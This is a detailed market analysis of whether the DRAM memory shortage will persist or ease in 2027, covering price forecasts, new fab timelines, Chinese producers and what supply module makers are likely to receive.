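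DIGITIMES went further on 4 August, with a Chinese headline saying that memory capacity for all of 2027 had sold out early. The English version, *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (Han, 2026), is more cautious. It describes capacity as "reportedly" sold out, and its summary says manufacturers have finished "much of" their allocation talks. Micron's figure from late September is another reason for caution, because "more than 75%" is an odd way to describe output that has completely sold out. Micron may have decided who would get the rest without signing firm contracts for it. Even a complete sell-out wouldn't mean that module makers got nothing, since some of the buyers may have been module makers.

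Agreement among these companies is weak evidence because they all sell memory and, like Apacer, gain when customers expect scarcity. Kwak spoke on the day SK hynix's shares began trading on Nasdaq, when a confident forecast was especially useful. The module makers also did not reach their views independently. Transcend was repeating what its suppliers had told it, and all three module makers depend on a small group of chip makers, so their warnings may amount to a single piece of evidence.

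Buyers' actions are more persuasive. Micron's customers had put up $32 billion by the end of September, mostly in cash, which they would have had little reason to do if they expected plentiful memory in 2027. Analysts who do not sell memory also expect a shortage. Yang and Li reported that UBS expects DRAM to remain short until at least the second quarter of 2028. TrendForce expects the gap between supply and demand to widen in 2027, but adds that some cloud companies already have negative free cash flow and that high memory prices may affect how much they invest and buy.

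## The case that the shortage will ease during 2027

By late November 2026, forecasters expected DRAM prices to level off during 2027. Some Chinese cloud companies had cut their memory orders, and the AI processor designer Nvidia had begun to consider using less memory in a future product. If AI companies stop buying all the memory they can get, memory chip makers will need other customers, and module makers could keep some of the supply that Chang expected them to lose.

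### How much further prices would rise

At an event in Seoul on 18 November, TrendForce forecast that general-purpose DRAM prices would rise 10–15% in the last quarter of 2026 and more slowly after that, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). The table's last column compounds the quarterly forecasts for 2027.

| Quarter | Forecast change from previous quarter | Total change since Q4 2026 |
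|---|---|---|
| Q4 2026 | Up 10–15% | – |
| Q1 2027 | Up 5–10% | Up 5–10% |
| Q2 2027 | Up 3–8% | Up 8–19% |
| Q3 2027 | Up 0–5% | Up 8–25% |
| Q4 2027 | Up 0–5% | Up 8–31% |

A rise of 8–31% over a year would be a sharp slowdown, since conventional DRAM contract prices nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 alone. But buyers would still pay much more in 2027 than in 2026, because prices rose so steeply during 2026. At the midpoints of TrendForce's quarterly figures, the 2027 average price would be about 45% above the 2026 average. Even if prices stopped rising at the end of 2026, the 2027 average would be about 27% higher.

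Forecasts that seem to conflict can therefore both be right. 이데일리's *반도체 가격 떨어져도 계약가 올랐다…비관론 정점* (2026) reports a prediction that the shortage will deepen and that Samsung's and SK hynix's average DRAM selling prices will rise by 40% in 2027. The average could rise that much even if prices barely moved after the middle of the year.

Counterpoint expects smaller price increases until the first quarter of 2027 and stable prices from around the middle of the year, EconoTimes reported. In October its research director Kang Kyung-soo had expected prices to start stabilising in the last quarter of 2026, as more customers signed long-term agreements, and to fall by 20–30% in 2028. 황 (2026), in *[아이포럼 2026]"2028년 메모리 공급 늘지만 빅테크 구매 여력 줄어* adds that Kang did not regard this as a glut. Kang expected chip makers to redirect memory from servers to phones, cars and other products, which would bring prices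 back to normal. Module makers would presumably benefit from this shift, but it would come a year too late to affect Chang's forecast for 2027.

TrendForce became a little more cautious at the end of November. In its main scenario, prices are flat in the second half of 2027 and fall in 2028, according to 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026). In its pessimistic scenario, the turning point comes in the fourth quarter of 2027, according to DoNews' *DRAM需求不确定性上升，2027下半年价格或转跌* (2026), a machine-written brief. 서 (2026), in *D램 호황에 '정점' 경고…"이르면 내년 말 가격 하락*, gives the same quarter as the earliest date for a fall.

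TrendForce was concerned that several developments could slow data centre construction. US policy might change, Nvidia might alter how it helps to finance "neoclouds" (smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI computing), and international tensions could affect where advanced chips may be shipped. Memory buyers were reviewing their plans for 2027 and 2028, and their purchasing had slowed slightly.

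Kim Yong-kwan, a Samsung executive, played down the risk from neoclouds, saying they make up only about 8% of the market. But if they buy close to 8% of the memory, a one-quarter drop in their orders would be enough to close the 1–2% shortfall TrendForce estimates for 2026. TrendForce expects a wider shortfall in 2027.

By then, DRAM prices were rising by only about 1%, and NAND prices had fallen for the first time in almost two years, according to 이데일리's *꺾인 낸드값, 정체된 D램…확 당겨진 메모리 정점론* (2026). On the spot market, a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip cost $60.33 on 27 November, down 0.7% from the previous reading. Some buyers in China and elsewhere were postponing purchases because memory had become too expensive, although DRAM had just set a price record for the tenth month in a row, according to 이데일리's *D램값 10개월 연속 사상 최고…中업체들 "너무 비싸" 구매 보류* (2026). Postponed purchases are weak evidence that the shortage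 is ending, because many of these buyers will still need the memory later.

### What happened when Chinese cloud companies cut their orders

On 25 November, TrendForce lowered its forecast for DRAM revenue in 2027 to $1.153 trillion, which would still be 69% more than in 2026. Some cloud companies had cut their orders for server memory and data-centre SSDs, according to 凤凰网's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026).

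The new figure is below TrendForce's previous forecast but 28% above the $903.3 billion it predicted in May, two months before Chang's warning. TrendForce must therefore have raised its forecast by roughly $250 billion or more after May, then reversed part of the increase. The November cut shows that expectations had become too high by the autumn, but not that the market was weaker than forecasters had thought when Chang spoke.

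The forecast growth of 69% also makes the change in 2027 look larger than it would feel to buyers. It implies DRAM revenue of about $682 billion in 2026. Chip makers earned about $252 billion of that in the first half, which leaves $430 billion for the second. At the second-half rate, they would earn $861 billion in 2027, and the forecast is only about 34% higher than that.

권 (2026) reports in *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어* that some Chinese cloud companies began reducing their 2027 orders for server DRAM early in the fourth quarter. They kept the volumes in their long-term agreements and cut only the extra purchases they had planned. North American cloud companies quickly took the freed-up DRAM, so TrendForce still expects supply to be tight throughout 2027.

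The same companies also cut their SSD orders because they had trouble getting AI processors, held large stocks of memory and were slow to make money from AI. This time North American buyers did not make up the difference. TrendForce expects NAND output to grow by 25–30% in 2027. It expects contract prices to fall by up to 5% in the first quarter, with declines across all NAND products from the second quarter.

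NAND is a useful precedent for expecting the DRAM shortage to ease. In late July, TrendForce expected NAND prices to come under pressure in the second half of 2027. Four months later, it expected them to stop rising or fall in the first quarter. Chang's July prediction that NAND would remain scarce until mid-2027 now looks doubtful. DRAM forecasts could change just as quickly if North American companies stopped taking the supply that others give up.

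Some DRAM demand may also be temporary. According to TrendForce's *Global Memory Supply-Demand Divergence* (2026), buyers were ordering early to protect themselves, which widened the deficit. A company with a large stock can later cut orders without using less memory, as the Chinese companies' SSD orders show.

Most forecasters who lowered their expectations still thought DRAM would be a stronger market than NAND. The broker GF Securities cut its forecast for 2027 DRAM prices after the Chinese cuts but expected DRAM to hold up better than NAND, according to EconoTimes' *GF Securities Lowers 2027 DRAM Price Forecast Amid Some China Order Cuts* (2026). Gartner (2026), a research firm, forecast in August that all memory revenue would reach $1.08 trillion in 2027, almost $500 billion less than TrendForce's lowered total for DRAM and NAND. Both firms still expected memory to be in short supply,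 so a lower revenue forecast does not by itself mean that supply will ease.

### Whether cloud companies can keep paying

The best reason to expect the shortage to ease may be TrendForce's August estimate that memory will take 68% of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2027, up from 47% in 2026. For every $100 these companies spend in 2026, $47 goes to memory and $53 to everything else. If their total spending rises by 50%, as TrendForce expects, that $100 becomes $150 in 2027, with $102 for memory and $48 for everything else. That remainder, which covers buildings, power equipment and processors, among other things, would fall by about 9% in a year when TrendForce expects server shipments to grow by more than 17%.

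That combination is hard to believe. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) describes how cloud companies could avoid it, either by raising their total spending even further or by putting less memory in each system. Memory prices could also rise less than TrendForce expected in August, and by November its own forecasts had begun to show smaller increases. The November figures imply that the whole memory market will grow by about 56% in 2027. For memory to take 68% of their budgets, the large cloud companies would have to increase their spending on it by 117%, so other buyers' spending would have to grow much more slowly.

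Raising total spending would also be difficult. Kang said that large technology companies' capital spending had reached more than 80% of the cash their operations generate, up from less than 50% in the past. At Microsoft it was 96%. If a company at 80% raised its capital spending by half, it would need 20% more operating cash to cover it, and Microsoft would need 44% more. Companies can borrow for a time, and several have strong reasons to keep building. But Kang expected their investment growth to slow in 2027 and perhaps reach zero in 2028.

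High memory prices could therefore end the shortage by making AI projects unaffordable. This would probably happen gradually, because cloud companies have already committed to buying a great deal of memory under long-term agreements. They would first cut purchases not covered by these agreements, as the Chinese companies did, and those are the chips that module makers have the best chance of getting.

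### Nvidia's smaller memory configurations

Cloud companies and server makers have already tried to use less memory by reducing the RDIMM capacity of some servers in the first half of 2026, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026). Prices kept rising sharply, so they saved too little memory to relieve the market.

Nvidia then halved the capacity of the LPDDR5X modules on its next-generation Vera Rubin boards after concluding that LPDDR5X would probably remain scarce through 2027. Early in the third quarter, it also began to reconsider the HBM for Rubin Ultra, a later AI processor. It had planned to use stacks of 12 DRAM dies made to the new HBM4e standard, but was now also considering 8-die stacks of HBM4e, or stacks of 12 or 8 dies of the older HBM4. By early August, Nvidia had not decided, and several cloud companies were considering less HBM for their own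 AI chips.

An 8-die stack needs a third fewer dies than a 12-die stack and is easier to assemble. If each layer again had a 99% chance of surviving assembly, about 8% of stacks would fail instead of 11%. The change could free a lot of wafers if Nvidia bought the same number of stacks, but the dies for 100 12-die stacks are enough for 150 8-die stacks, which Nvidia could use to build more processors. TrendForce describes this trade-off between the memory in each processor and the number of processors Nvidia can ship. It thinks Nvidia's priorities for Rubin Ultra are faster data transfer first and higher shipments second, and that any reduction in memory per processor would probably come from using fewer layers.

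The reasons for the review also suggest scarcity. TrendForce attributes the review to uncertainty about when 12-die HBM4e will be ready and to a DRAM shortage that limits how many wafers chip makers can devote to HBM. Nvidia was adapting to a shortage that it expected to continue.

A real cut in HBM production would help other buyers considerably. If HBM took 27% of the three largest DRAM makers' wafers at the end of 2027 instead of the expected 30%, conventional DRAM would get about 4% more wafers. Module makers could benefit substantially if direct customers did not take the extra chips first.

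Chip makers may have a financial reason to limit HBM production. TrendForce forecasts that HBM4 will sell for $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, EconoTimes reported. DDR5 sold for about $3.77 per gigabit on the spot market in late November, and a wafer yields about three times as many gigabits of DDR5 as of HBM. At that price, a wafer of DDR5 would bring in about twice as much as a wafer of HBM4, even at the top of TrendForce's range. The comparison is rough because chip makers sell most of their output at contract prices. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) similarly found that HBM sold for almost the same price as conventional DRAM while costing about three times as much to make. However, TechInsights expects HBM prices to rise above those of conventional DRAM, and any wafers that chip makers moved to DDR5 could still end up in server modules.

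### What an easier market would mean for module makers

TrendForce's volume estimates are more encouraging for module makers than its price forecasts. It estimated in August that HBM and RDIMMs would account for 51% of DRAM bits in 2026, and that the supply of server DRAM and HBM would grow by 27% in 2027. The DRAM left for all other uses will grow by about 21% if total output grows by 24%, as TrendForce has also forecast, or by about 13% if total output grows by 20%.

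These figures come from different reports, and some of the remaining DRAM is LPDDR5X that AI servers will use. But the figures still seriously weaken Chang's explanation. If the DRAM supply outside servers grows at all, AI demand alone cannot account for a 70% cut. For a cut that large, chip makers would also have to give module makers a smaller share of that supply and give PC makers, phone makers and other direct customers a larger one, even though TrendForce expects phone and notebook shipments to fall.

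Chip makers might do that, and a flat contract price would not show it, because contract prices don't reflect the orders that chip makers refused. Prices can level off even if module makers get no extra supply, either because long-term agreements cap them or because PC and phone makers cannot afford to pay more.

The Chinese order cuts show how this can work. They freed DRAM that no long-term agreement covered, which is what a module maker without such an agreement needs. TrendForce reported that North American cloud companies took it. Some of it may have been finished server modules that module makers could not have used, but chip makers could have put many of the same DDR5 chips into other products. This is only one episode, and the volume may have been small, but it is the closest thing so far to a direct test of who benefits when a large buyer cuts its orders.

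SK hynix has little left to offer new customers. According to *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족* (권, 2026), the company said in October that signed agreements and those under negotiation covered practically all of its DRAM and HBM output until 2029. Signed agreements alone accounted for more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028. SK hynix benefits when buyers think memory is scarce, and negotiations can fail, but a customer that has signed a contract cannot easily back out just because prices have stopped rising.

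Chip makers could also respond to flat prices by producing less than they otherwise would. IDC (2026), another research firm, attributes part of the shortage to the major producers' decision to put profitability ahead of volume. It expects shortages in important parts of the market to continue beyond 2027.

A recovery late in 2027 would raise supply for only part of the year. Suppose module makers received chips at 30% of the 2026 rate for the first three quarters, then at the full 2026 rate in the fourth, when prices start to fall in TrendForce's pessimistic scenario. They would receive 47.5% of their 2026 supply over the year. The cut would be smaller than the 70% Chang warned of, but still more than half.

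Flat prices would make such a loss of supply harder to bear. If a module maker's DRAM volume fell to 30% of the 2026 level while its average selling price rose by 45%, its DRAM revenue would fall by about 56%. To keep revenue steady, it would have to charge more than three times its average 2026 price.

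## How soon new factories and Chinese producers can add supply

New factories could spare module makers much of this loss if they added enough DRAM in 2027, but the biggest new sites will supply very little before 2028. A memory factory takes about three years to go from bare ground to large-scale output. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron are all building, and Chinese producers are expanding too, but most of the growth in 2027 will have to come from factories that already existed in 2026.

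### From breaking ground to saleable chips

A chip maker first puts up the building and prepares a clean room inside it. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix invests $15.1B to build first fab plant*, SK hynix broke ground in February 2025 on Y1, its first factory at Yongin, near Seoul. It plans to open the first clean room in February 2027, 24 months later. The dates in TrendForce's *Memory Giants Race Ahead* (2026) imply similar schedules for two later SK hynix factories: 23 months for Y2, a second DRAM factory at Yongin, and 22 months for M17, a NAND factory.

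The production machines, or tools, come next. They need pipes, power and chemicals before they can run. At P5, Samsung's new plant in Pyeongtaek, contractors announced orders for clean-room products in July 2026, pipework in September and electrical work in October, according to *삼성전자 평택 P5 '속도전'…건설 넘어 생산설비 발주 시동* (박, 2026). Samsung has to choose the tools long before they arrive. *삼성 평택 5공장, 10조+α 반도체 장비 발주 임박* (권, 2026) reported that in July the company was close to selecting suppliers for P5's first line but did not expect delivery until the middle of 2027.

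Engineers then spend months installing and adjusting the tools. Samsung aims to start installing tools for its next DRAM manufacturing process in the second quarter of 2027 and to start volume production by the end of that year, according to *Samsung advances 1d DRAM roadmap; pilot production eyed by end-2027* (Tsai, 2026).

Even then, the line may produce few chips the company can sell. Yield, the share of working dies on each wafer, usually starts low and improves as engineers find the causes of defects. Large customers also test samples before they approve a chip from a new factory. SemiMedia reported that Micron expects to begin volume production at its first new Idaho factory in mid-2027, but that customer approval and the increase in output will continue into 2028.

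| Stage | Approximate time | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking ground to first clean room | 22–24 months | Yongin Y1 and Y2, M17 |
| Clean room or first tools to first production | 6–10 months | Yongin Y1, Samsung's next DRAM process |
| First production to substantial sales | 6 months or more | Micron in Idaho |

Y1, SK hynix's first fab in Yongin, is due to open its clean room in February 2027. Engineers will then set up the tools, and the first production wafers are due in the fourth quarter (이, 2026, *골조 끝낸 SK하이닉스 용인 1기 팹, 내년 4분기 첫 양산…'트리니티팹'도 베일 벗었다*). Packaging and testing take more time, so most of the chips will probably reach customers in 2028. News reports often give an earlier production date because they treat the opening of a clean room as the start of production, as 财联社 did when it reported that Y1 would start production in February 2027.

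### What the new projects can add in 2027

SK hynix's Yongin schedule looks fairly reliable. In February 2026, the company moved the opening of the first clean room forward from May to February 2027. By early November, builders had finished the frame, and the first phase was more than 85% complete. But this phase covers only one of the six clean rooms planned for Y1, and SK hynix does not expect to finish the second phase until June 2028.

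The dates for P5 are less certain. In April, Nikkei Asia reported that Samsung did not expect the plant to operate until 2028 or later (Chee, 2026, *Memory Makers Only Expect To Meet 60% Of Demand By End 2027*). Three months later, 财联社 gave July 2027 as the start of production. Samsung has sped up. By September it was negotiating with tool makers to begin installation in the second quarter of 2027 (东方财富网, 2026, *抢抓AI存储需求！三星加快建设P5晶圆厂 设备进厂提前至明年Q2*), and 박 narrows this to May or June. If production starts the usual six to ten months after installation begins, it will start between November 2027 and April 2028, so July looks much too early.

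Lines that start so late can add little to the year's total. Suppose the new lines at Yongin, P5 and Idaho will eventually raise world DRAM output by 10%, and that they run at a quarter of that level in the last three months of 2027. They would add only about 0.6% to supply for the year. In the earlier example, where module makers' supply falls from 10 units to 5.2, receiving all the extra chips would raise it only to about 5.8.

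Module makers are unlikely to get many of the new factories' chips. Wccftech's *Samsung Memory Production To See a Measly 5 Percent Increase* predicts that the Idaho factory, Samsung's larger Pyeongtaek campus and SK hynix's M15X factory in Cheongju will mainly serve HBM demand. SK hynix planned to complete M15X in November 2025, so unlike Yongin, it could increase output significantly in 2027. But SK hynix approved it specifically to meet demand for HBM and other new types of DRAM.

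Converting an old factory is faster than building a new one because the clean room already exists. Samsung has closed an older NAND line at its Hwaseong campus and is expanding DRAM production there (Chen, 2026, *Samsung boosts Hwaseong DRAM capacity as it converts older NAND lines*). General-purpose DRAM capacity should rise by about 15% by the end of 2026, early enough to help throughout 2027. It is unclear whether the 15% applies to the campus or to all of Samsung. This is probably the most useful of the Korean projects for module makers, though some of the added output may be DDR5 chips for server modules.

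Winbond, which makes the older kinds of DRAM that Apacer's industrial customers need, is also expanding an existing factory. Its Kaohsiung plant is going from 15,000 to 24,000 wafers a month, according to Borecraft's *Winbond’s specialty memory lines are sold out into 2027*, an AI-assisted digest of other reports. The extra 9,000 wafers a month are a large increase for Winbond but few by industry standards. Samsung's P5 Fab 2, a second plant beside P5, should eventually process 200,000 to 300,000 a month, according to DoNews' *三星提前半年启动平泽P5 Fab 2晶圆厂建设* (2026). Customers have already booked all of Winbond's DRAM for 2026 and 2027, so Apacer, which in June was considering buying DDR4 from Winbond, would benefit only if it is one of those customers or if one of them gives up its place.

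| Project | First production | Expected volume | Intended product | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, Hwaseong conversion | During 2026 | General-purpose capacity up about 15% | General-purpose DRAM | Chen |
| Winbond, Kaohsiung | Expanding in 2026 and 2027 | From 15,000 to 24,000 wafers a month | Specialty DRAM, including DDR4 | Borecraft |
| Micron, Idaho | Mid-2027 | Substantial output only in 2028 | Probably HBM first | SemiMedia, Wccftech |
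| SK hynix, Yongin Y1 | Fourth quarter of 2027 | First of six clean rooms | DRAM, probably including HBM | 이, SK hynix |
| Samsung, P5 first line | Around the end of 2027, if tools arrive by June | With P5 Fab 2, about as much as Samsung's four older Pyeongtaek plants | Advanced DRAM, probably including HBM | 박, TrendForce |
| Samsung, P5 Fab 2 | 2029 | 200,000–300,000 wafers a month | Advanced DRAM | DoNews, TrendForce |

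Forecasters knew about most of these projects when they predicted that total DRAM output would grow by 20–24% in 2027. A factory that opens on schedule therefore gives module makers no more supply than those forecasts already assume. To provide more, it would have to open early, reach good yields unusually fast or make a different mix of products.

The new factories should add more supply in 2028. MS Hwang, a research director at Counterpoint, told Benzinga that this was the earliest year in which all the expansion plans could contribute to output together. *삼성전자 "메모리 공급난 2028년에도 지속"…HBM4E·HBM5도 변수* (권, 2026) reports that Samsung said in October that higher investment in 2027 would hardly raise bit output in 2028. That seems too pessimistic as a general rule, because SK hynix will be installing tools at Yongin in early 2027 that should produce memory throughout 2028. Samsung's view is more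 convincing for factories that companies only start building in 2027.

Like Micron, Samsung expects each bit of newer HBM to displace more bits of conventional DRAM than older HBM does, because newer HBM will have larger dies and more layers of metal wiring. A new factory may therefore add fewer bits than its wafer capacity suggests.

### How far planned growth falls short

The best-known estimate of the gap, from Nikkei Asia's April report, is that memory makers will meet only about 60% of demand by the end of 2027. The report also cited Counterpoint's view that production had to grow by 12% to end the shortage, while current plans provided for only 7.5%. Taken literally, the 60% estimate means customers would not get two of every five chips they want.

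The annual growth rates, 7.5% for supply and 12% for demand, suggest a much smaller shortfall. If supply and demand both start at 100, they reach 107.5 and 112 after a year, so producers would meet 96% of demand. After two years at the same rates, producers would still meet 92%. The 60% may instead be the ratio of the two growth rates, since 7.5 is 62.5% of 12. Mujtaba's *Memory Makers Will Only Meet 60% of DRAM Demand Through 2027* quotes a Nikkei sentence that fits this reading fairly well, in which the top American and South Korean suppliers are raising production "at a pace that will meet only about 60% of demand".

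SemiMedia reported that Micron could meet only half to two-thirds of its key customers' medium-term demand, which gives the literal reading some support. But this figure, like the similar one from Micron's Japanese president, may count some orders more than once.

The effect on module makers depends heavily on which supply estimate is used. If they start with 10 of every 100 units and direct customers take 12% more in 2027, supply growth of 7.5% would leave module makers with 6.7 units, a cut of 33%. If producers could meet only 60% of demand, direct customers could take the entire supply and still be short, leaving none for module makers. Chang's warning of a 70% cut falls between these two results.

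Counterpoint's estimate may also be out of date. The forecast 财联社 reported in July had memory wafer supply growing by 12% a year in 2027 and 2028, the rate Counterpoint had considered sufficient in April. The two figures may not be comparable, although Counterpoint's 7.5% probably also refers to wafers, because it is far below forecasts for growth in bits. The July forecast still showed a shortage because it had demand for non-HBM memory growing by 22%.

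### What CXMT could contribute

Chinese producers could add supply sooner than the new Korean and American sites. Judging by its growing share of industry revenue, CXMT, the largest Chinese DRAM maker, doubled its revenue from about $7.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $14.7 billion in the second.

Higher prices account for most of CXMT's revenue growth. If its prices rose by 58–63%, in line with TrendForce's forecast for conventional DRAM, it sold 22–26% more memory than in the previous quarter. If they rose by 80%, the higher figure that Eastmoney reported, it sold only about 11% more. CXMT is unlikely to be a cheap alternative while the shortage lasts, because it can charge scarcity prices like other producers.

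CXMT would have to grow much faster to replace the supply that module makers could lose. In the earlier example, a 70% cut would take 7 of the module makers' 10 units. If CXMT makes about 10 of the 100 units of conventional DRAM, roughly in line with its revenue share, it would have to raise output by 70% in a year to replace those 7 units, and sell all of the increase to module makers.

Growth of that size is possible in theory. Mujtaba reported that CXMT and YMTC, another Chinese memory maker, were working on three new factories that would double their total output. One was starting up and the other two were due to follow later in 2026, early enough to affect supply in 2027. But YMTC mainly makes NAND, so the doubling includes NAND as well as DRAM. New production lines also take time to reach good yields.

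CXMT's shares began trading in mainland China on July 27, 2026, and investors traded more than 140 billion yuan of them that day, according to headlines on 东方财富网. A listing makes it easier to pay for factories, but money raised in July 2026 can add little to output in 2027 unless CXMT already had clean rooms ready for tools.

Chinese producers may find it harder to obtain chipmaking tools than to pay for them. The United States restricts exports of advanced chipmaking equipment to China, and TechInsights' *Outlook Summit Series* names CXMT among the companies affected. In 2025, Hwang's *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 18* noted that CXMT's new factories in Shanghai were putting research and development ahead of capacity.

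财联社's July article describes 3D DRAM as one possible way around the equipment problem. This design packs more memory into a chip without shrinking the features on its surface, which could reduce the need for the most advanced patterning tools. People in the industry told the outlet that CXMT's commercial use of 3D DRAM was the only likely turning point for consumer electronics before about 2028. CXMT would still have to raise yields and win customers' approval, which is a slow process.

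Chinese phone makers, PC makers and cloud companies could buy much of CXMT's extra output. Notebookcheck's *Ex-Samsung exec says Chinese DRAM could end shortage* argues that this would still help other buyers if those companies bought less from the big three. But Taiwanese module makers might not get the chips this freed. When Chinese cloud companies cut their orders in autumn 2026, North American cloud companies took the DRAM.

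Kyung Kye-hyun, the former executive in Notebookcheck's headline, once ran Samsung's chip division and still advises the company. In May 2026, Kyung told a forum of South Korea's National Academy of Engineering that Chinese expansion would bring memory prices down from the second half of 2027 or early 2028. Kyung was urging South Korea to prepare for stronger Chinese competition, which may have encouraged a bold forecast. But a Samsung adviser gains little from predicting lower memory prices, so the forecast is more persuasive than another seller's warning of scarcity.

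Notebookcheck reports Kyung's estimate that Chinese capacity could reach six million wafers a month in the second half of 2027. That figure is almost certainly wrong, because it equals the capacity of 20 to 30 factories the size of P5 Fab 2, which Samsung does not expect to open until 2029. Six million a year, or 500,000 a month, would be far more believable, and someone might have mistaken a yearly figure for a monthly one.

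Kyung's dates do not depend on that number, and they are compatible with a hard year for module makers. If Chinese supply began to lower prices in late 2027, most of the year's shortage would already have happened. Chang's doubt that Chinese producers would bring quick relief therefore looks reasonable for 2027, but much less so for 2028. In *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 38*, Hwang already links CXMT and YMTC to a more aggressive supply outlook.

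### Whether the big three are holding supply back

The chip makers' own statements provide some of the evidence that they restrict supply on purpose. PC Gamer's *Memory crisis and sky-high DRAM prices could run past 2028* reports that Samsung told investors it would put long-term profitability ahead of rapid expansion, and quotes its aim to "minimize the risk of oversupply". In October 2026, SK hynix's finance chief, Kim Woo-hyun, said the company would put up buildings early but adjust tool installation and production to demand, 정 and 황 (2026) reported in *SK하닉 "신규 팹 건설 일정 앞당겨…클린룸, 단계별 오픈*. Samsung described almost the same policy that month.

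SK hynix expects to spend about 31 trillion won on the buildings and clean rooms of Y1, and Korea JoongAng Daily puts the cost of equipping them at another 120 trillion won. A company can therefore announce a large factory, spend about a fifth of the full cost, and wait to see whether customers still want the memory before buying the equipment.

Chinese brokers present this restraint as a reason to buy the companies' shares. According to 东方财富网, Guotai Haitong argued in July that investors underestimated the industry's "supply discipline". It reasoned that most new spending was going into buildings and clean rooms, and that producers could still delay output if demand weakened. Guolian Minsheng described the big three's strategy as "value over bit", meaning they would rather earn more from each bit than sell as many as possible. Because SK hynix's managers had said that very fast price rises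 were unhealthy, it thought the company wanted to release enough supply to prolong the boom, rather than hold back as much as possible to push prices to their peak.

Lack of money does not explain slow expansion in 2026. 권 (2026) reported in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"* that Samsung's chip division earned an operating profit of 106.5 trillion won in the third quarter alone and planned to invest 76.8 trillion won in the whole year.

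The companies defend themselves by pointing out that earlier booms ended badly. A chip maker decides to build years before it can sell the output, and rivals usually decide at the same time, so their factories open together and prices collapse. According to SemiAnalysis' *Memory Mania*, weaker suppliers have historically sold too little to pay for the next generation of technology, which made their costs even less competitive. Producers escaped the most recent glut partly by limiting output, which TechInsights' *Memory Market Outlook* credits with stabilising prices before 2024.

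That history makes caution about expanding reasonable for each company, even though it is expensive for customers. The three could therefore behave alike without a secret agreement. Competition law generally treats an agreement to limit output very differently from separate decisions to expand slowly, and the companies' public statements show only separate decisions.

The chip makers' recent behaviour doesn't fit a simple plan to withhold supply either. SK hynix brought its Yongin opening forward by three months, and TrendForce relays a report that Samsung's P5 is about six months ahead of schedule. Samsung also decided to build P5 and P5 Fab 2 at the same time instead of in sequence, though the government had requested the change. And a company with spare clean rooms would have had little need to close a NAND line to make space for DRAM. By late 2026, past caution was limiting supply more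 than any current refusal to produce, and the chip makers could not undo its effects in time for 2027, however much they spent.

DRAM suppliers had more freedom over which kinds of memory to make. In April 2025, before the steepest price rises, Gartner's *Forecast* (Pant, 2025) predicted that DRAM revenue would grow in the second half of that year as suppliers "actively reduce supply" by cutting older products. Those cuts directly hit DDR4 buyers such as Apacer's industrial customers. Suppliers will face the same choice of what to make when the new clean rooms open. Samsung had sold all of its 2027 HBM by October 2026 and customers were asking for more, so module makers have little reason to expect to get the first extra wafers.

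## What module makers have received since July 2026

New factories will add so little supply in 2027 that module makers depend on how chip makers divide the output of existing ones. By September 2026, suppliers had begun to notify module makers about their allocations. A late-October report, the most specific since Chang's warning, points to a cut of 30–50% lasting two or three quarters. That would be a severe shortage, but the loss over the year would be much smaller than 70%.

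### Supplier notices and delivery reports

Team Group's Gerry Chen mentioned the suppliers' notices in mid-September. Han, who reported the remarks, linked a worsening imbalance in 2027 to the spread of long-term agreements. The summary of the report gives no size for the cuts, so the notices support Chang's warning that supply could fall, but not the 70% figure. They also fit Chen's view from an interview earlier in the year, relayed in PC Gamer's *Team Group CEO warns that DRAM and SSD prices will still rise*. Chen estimated then that AI was taking 40–50% of total memory supply and that most of the memory made in 2026 and 2027 already had customers.

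TrendForce found on 2 October that chip makers were delivering the 2026 volumes they had agreed with PC makers and module makers. This helps with the unclear baseline of Chang's forecast, because planned and actual supply in 2026 should be close if deliveries matched the agreed volumes. Module makers may still have received far fewer chips than they wanted, since the agreed volumes may have been low.

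TrendForce also thought the supply of PC DRAM might shrink in 2027 as more capacity moved to servers, according to 蘇. The firm's earlier figures implied that the supply of all non-server DRAM would grow by 13–21%, but that total includes memory for phones, cars and other products. PC DRAM supply could shrink even as the total grows, which would be worse for module makers than the total suggests. Module makers would also have to compete for PC DRAM with PC makers, who were still buying aggressively in October because they expected supply to be tight in 2027.

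By contrast, the three largest producers were still cutting output of consumer DRAM, the older chips used in televisions and network equipment, so buyers relied heavily on Taiwanese suppliers. A module maker with good access to Nanya or Winbond could therefore replace some of the supply lost to those cuts, although SSD makers were also buying more of this memory.

Han's *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (2026), published on 27 October, is the only later report that gives a percentage. It cites industry sources who expected DRAM supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30–50% for the next two to three quarters. The summary does not specify which buyers would receive less. The sources probably meant deliveries to module makers, or to buyers without priority in general. They are very unlikely to have meant world output, since TrendForce expects it to grow by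 24% in 2027.

A cut of this size would reduce supply for the year by much less than the 70% Chang warned of, unless it lasted much longer than the sources expected. If deliveries ran 30–50% below the average 2026 rate through the first half of 2027 and then recovered fully, module makers would lose 15–25% of a year's supply. If the cut lasted through the third quarter, they would lose 22.5–37.5%. For the year's loss to reach 70% after a first half at 50% of the 2026 rate, deliveries in the second half would have to fall to 10% of the 2026 rate. If the first-half cut were 30%, the year's loss would be 65% even if deliveries stopped in the second half.

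The sources may instead have meant that supply would shrink by 30–50% in each successive quarter. Three 30% cuts in a row would leave 34% of the starting level, close to Chang's figure. But this reading is less natural, and it fits poorly with a headline that puts the maximum at 50%.

Han also reported that manufacturers were still restricting shipments, which seems to conflict with TrendForce's account of deliveries. Both reports could be right if chip makers were supplying the agreed volumes but refusing extra orders.

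Two days later, Adata's chairman, Simon Chen, predicted a wider gap between supply and demand in 2027 and a worse DRAM shortage, according to 三立新聞網's *25年來最猛獲利！威剛前三季賺336億 EPS首飆破百元大關*. Team Group expected the shortage to peak between the fourth quarter of 2026 and the second quarter of 2027, Han reported in *Team Group expands capacity 50% for AI and industrial control* (2026).

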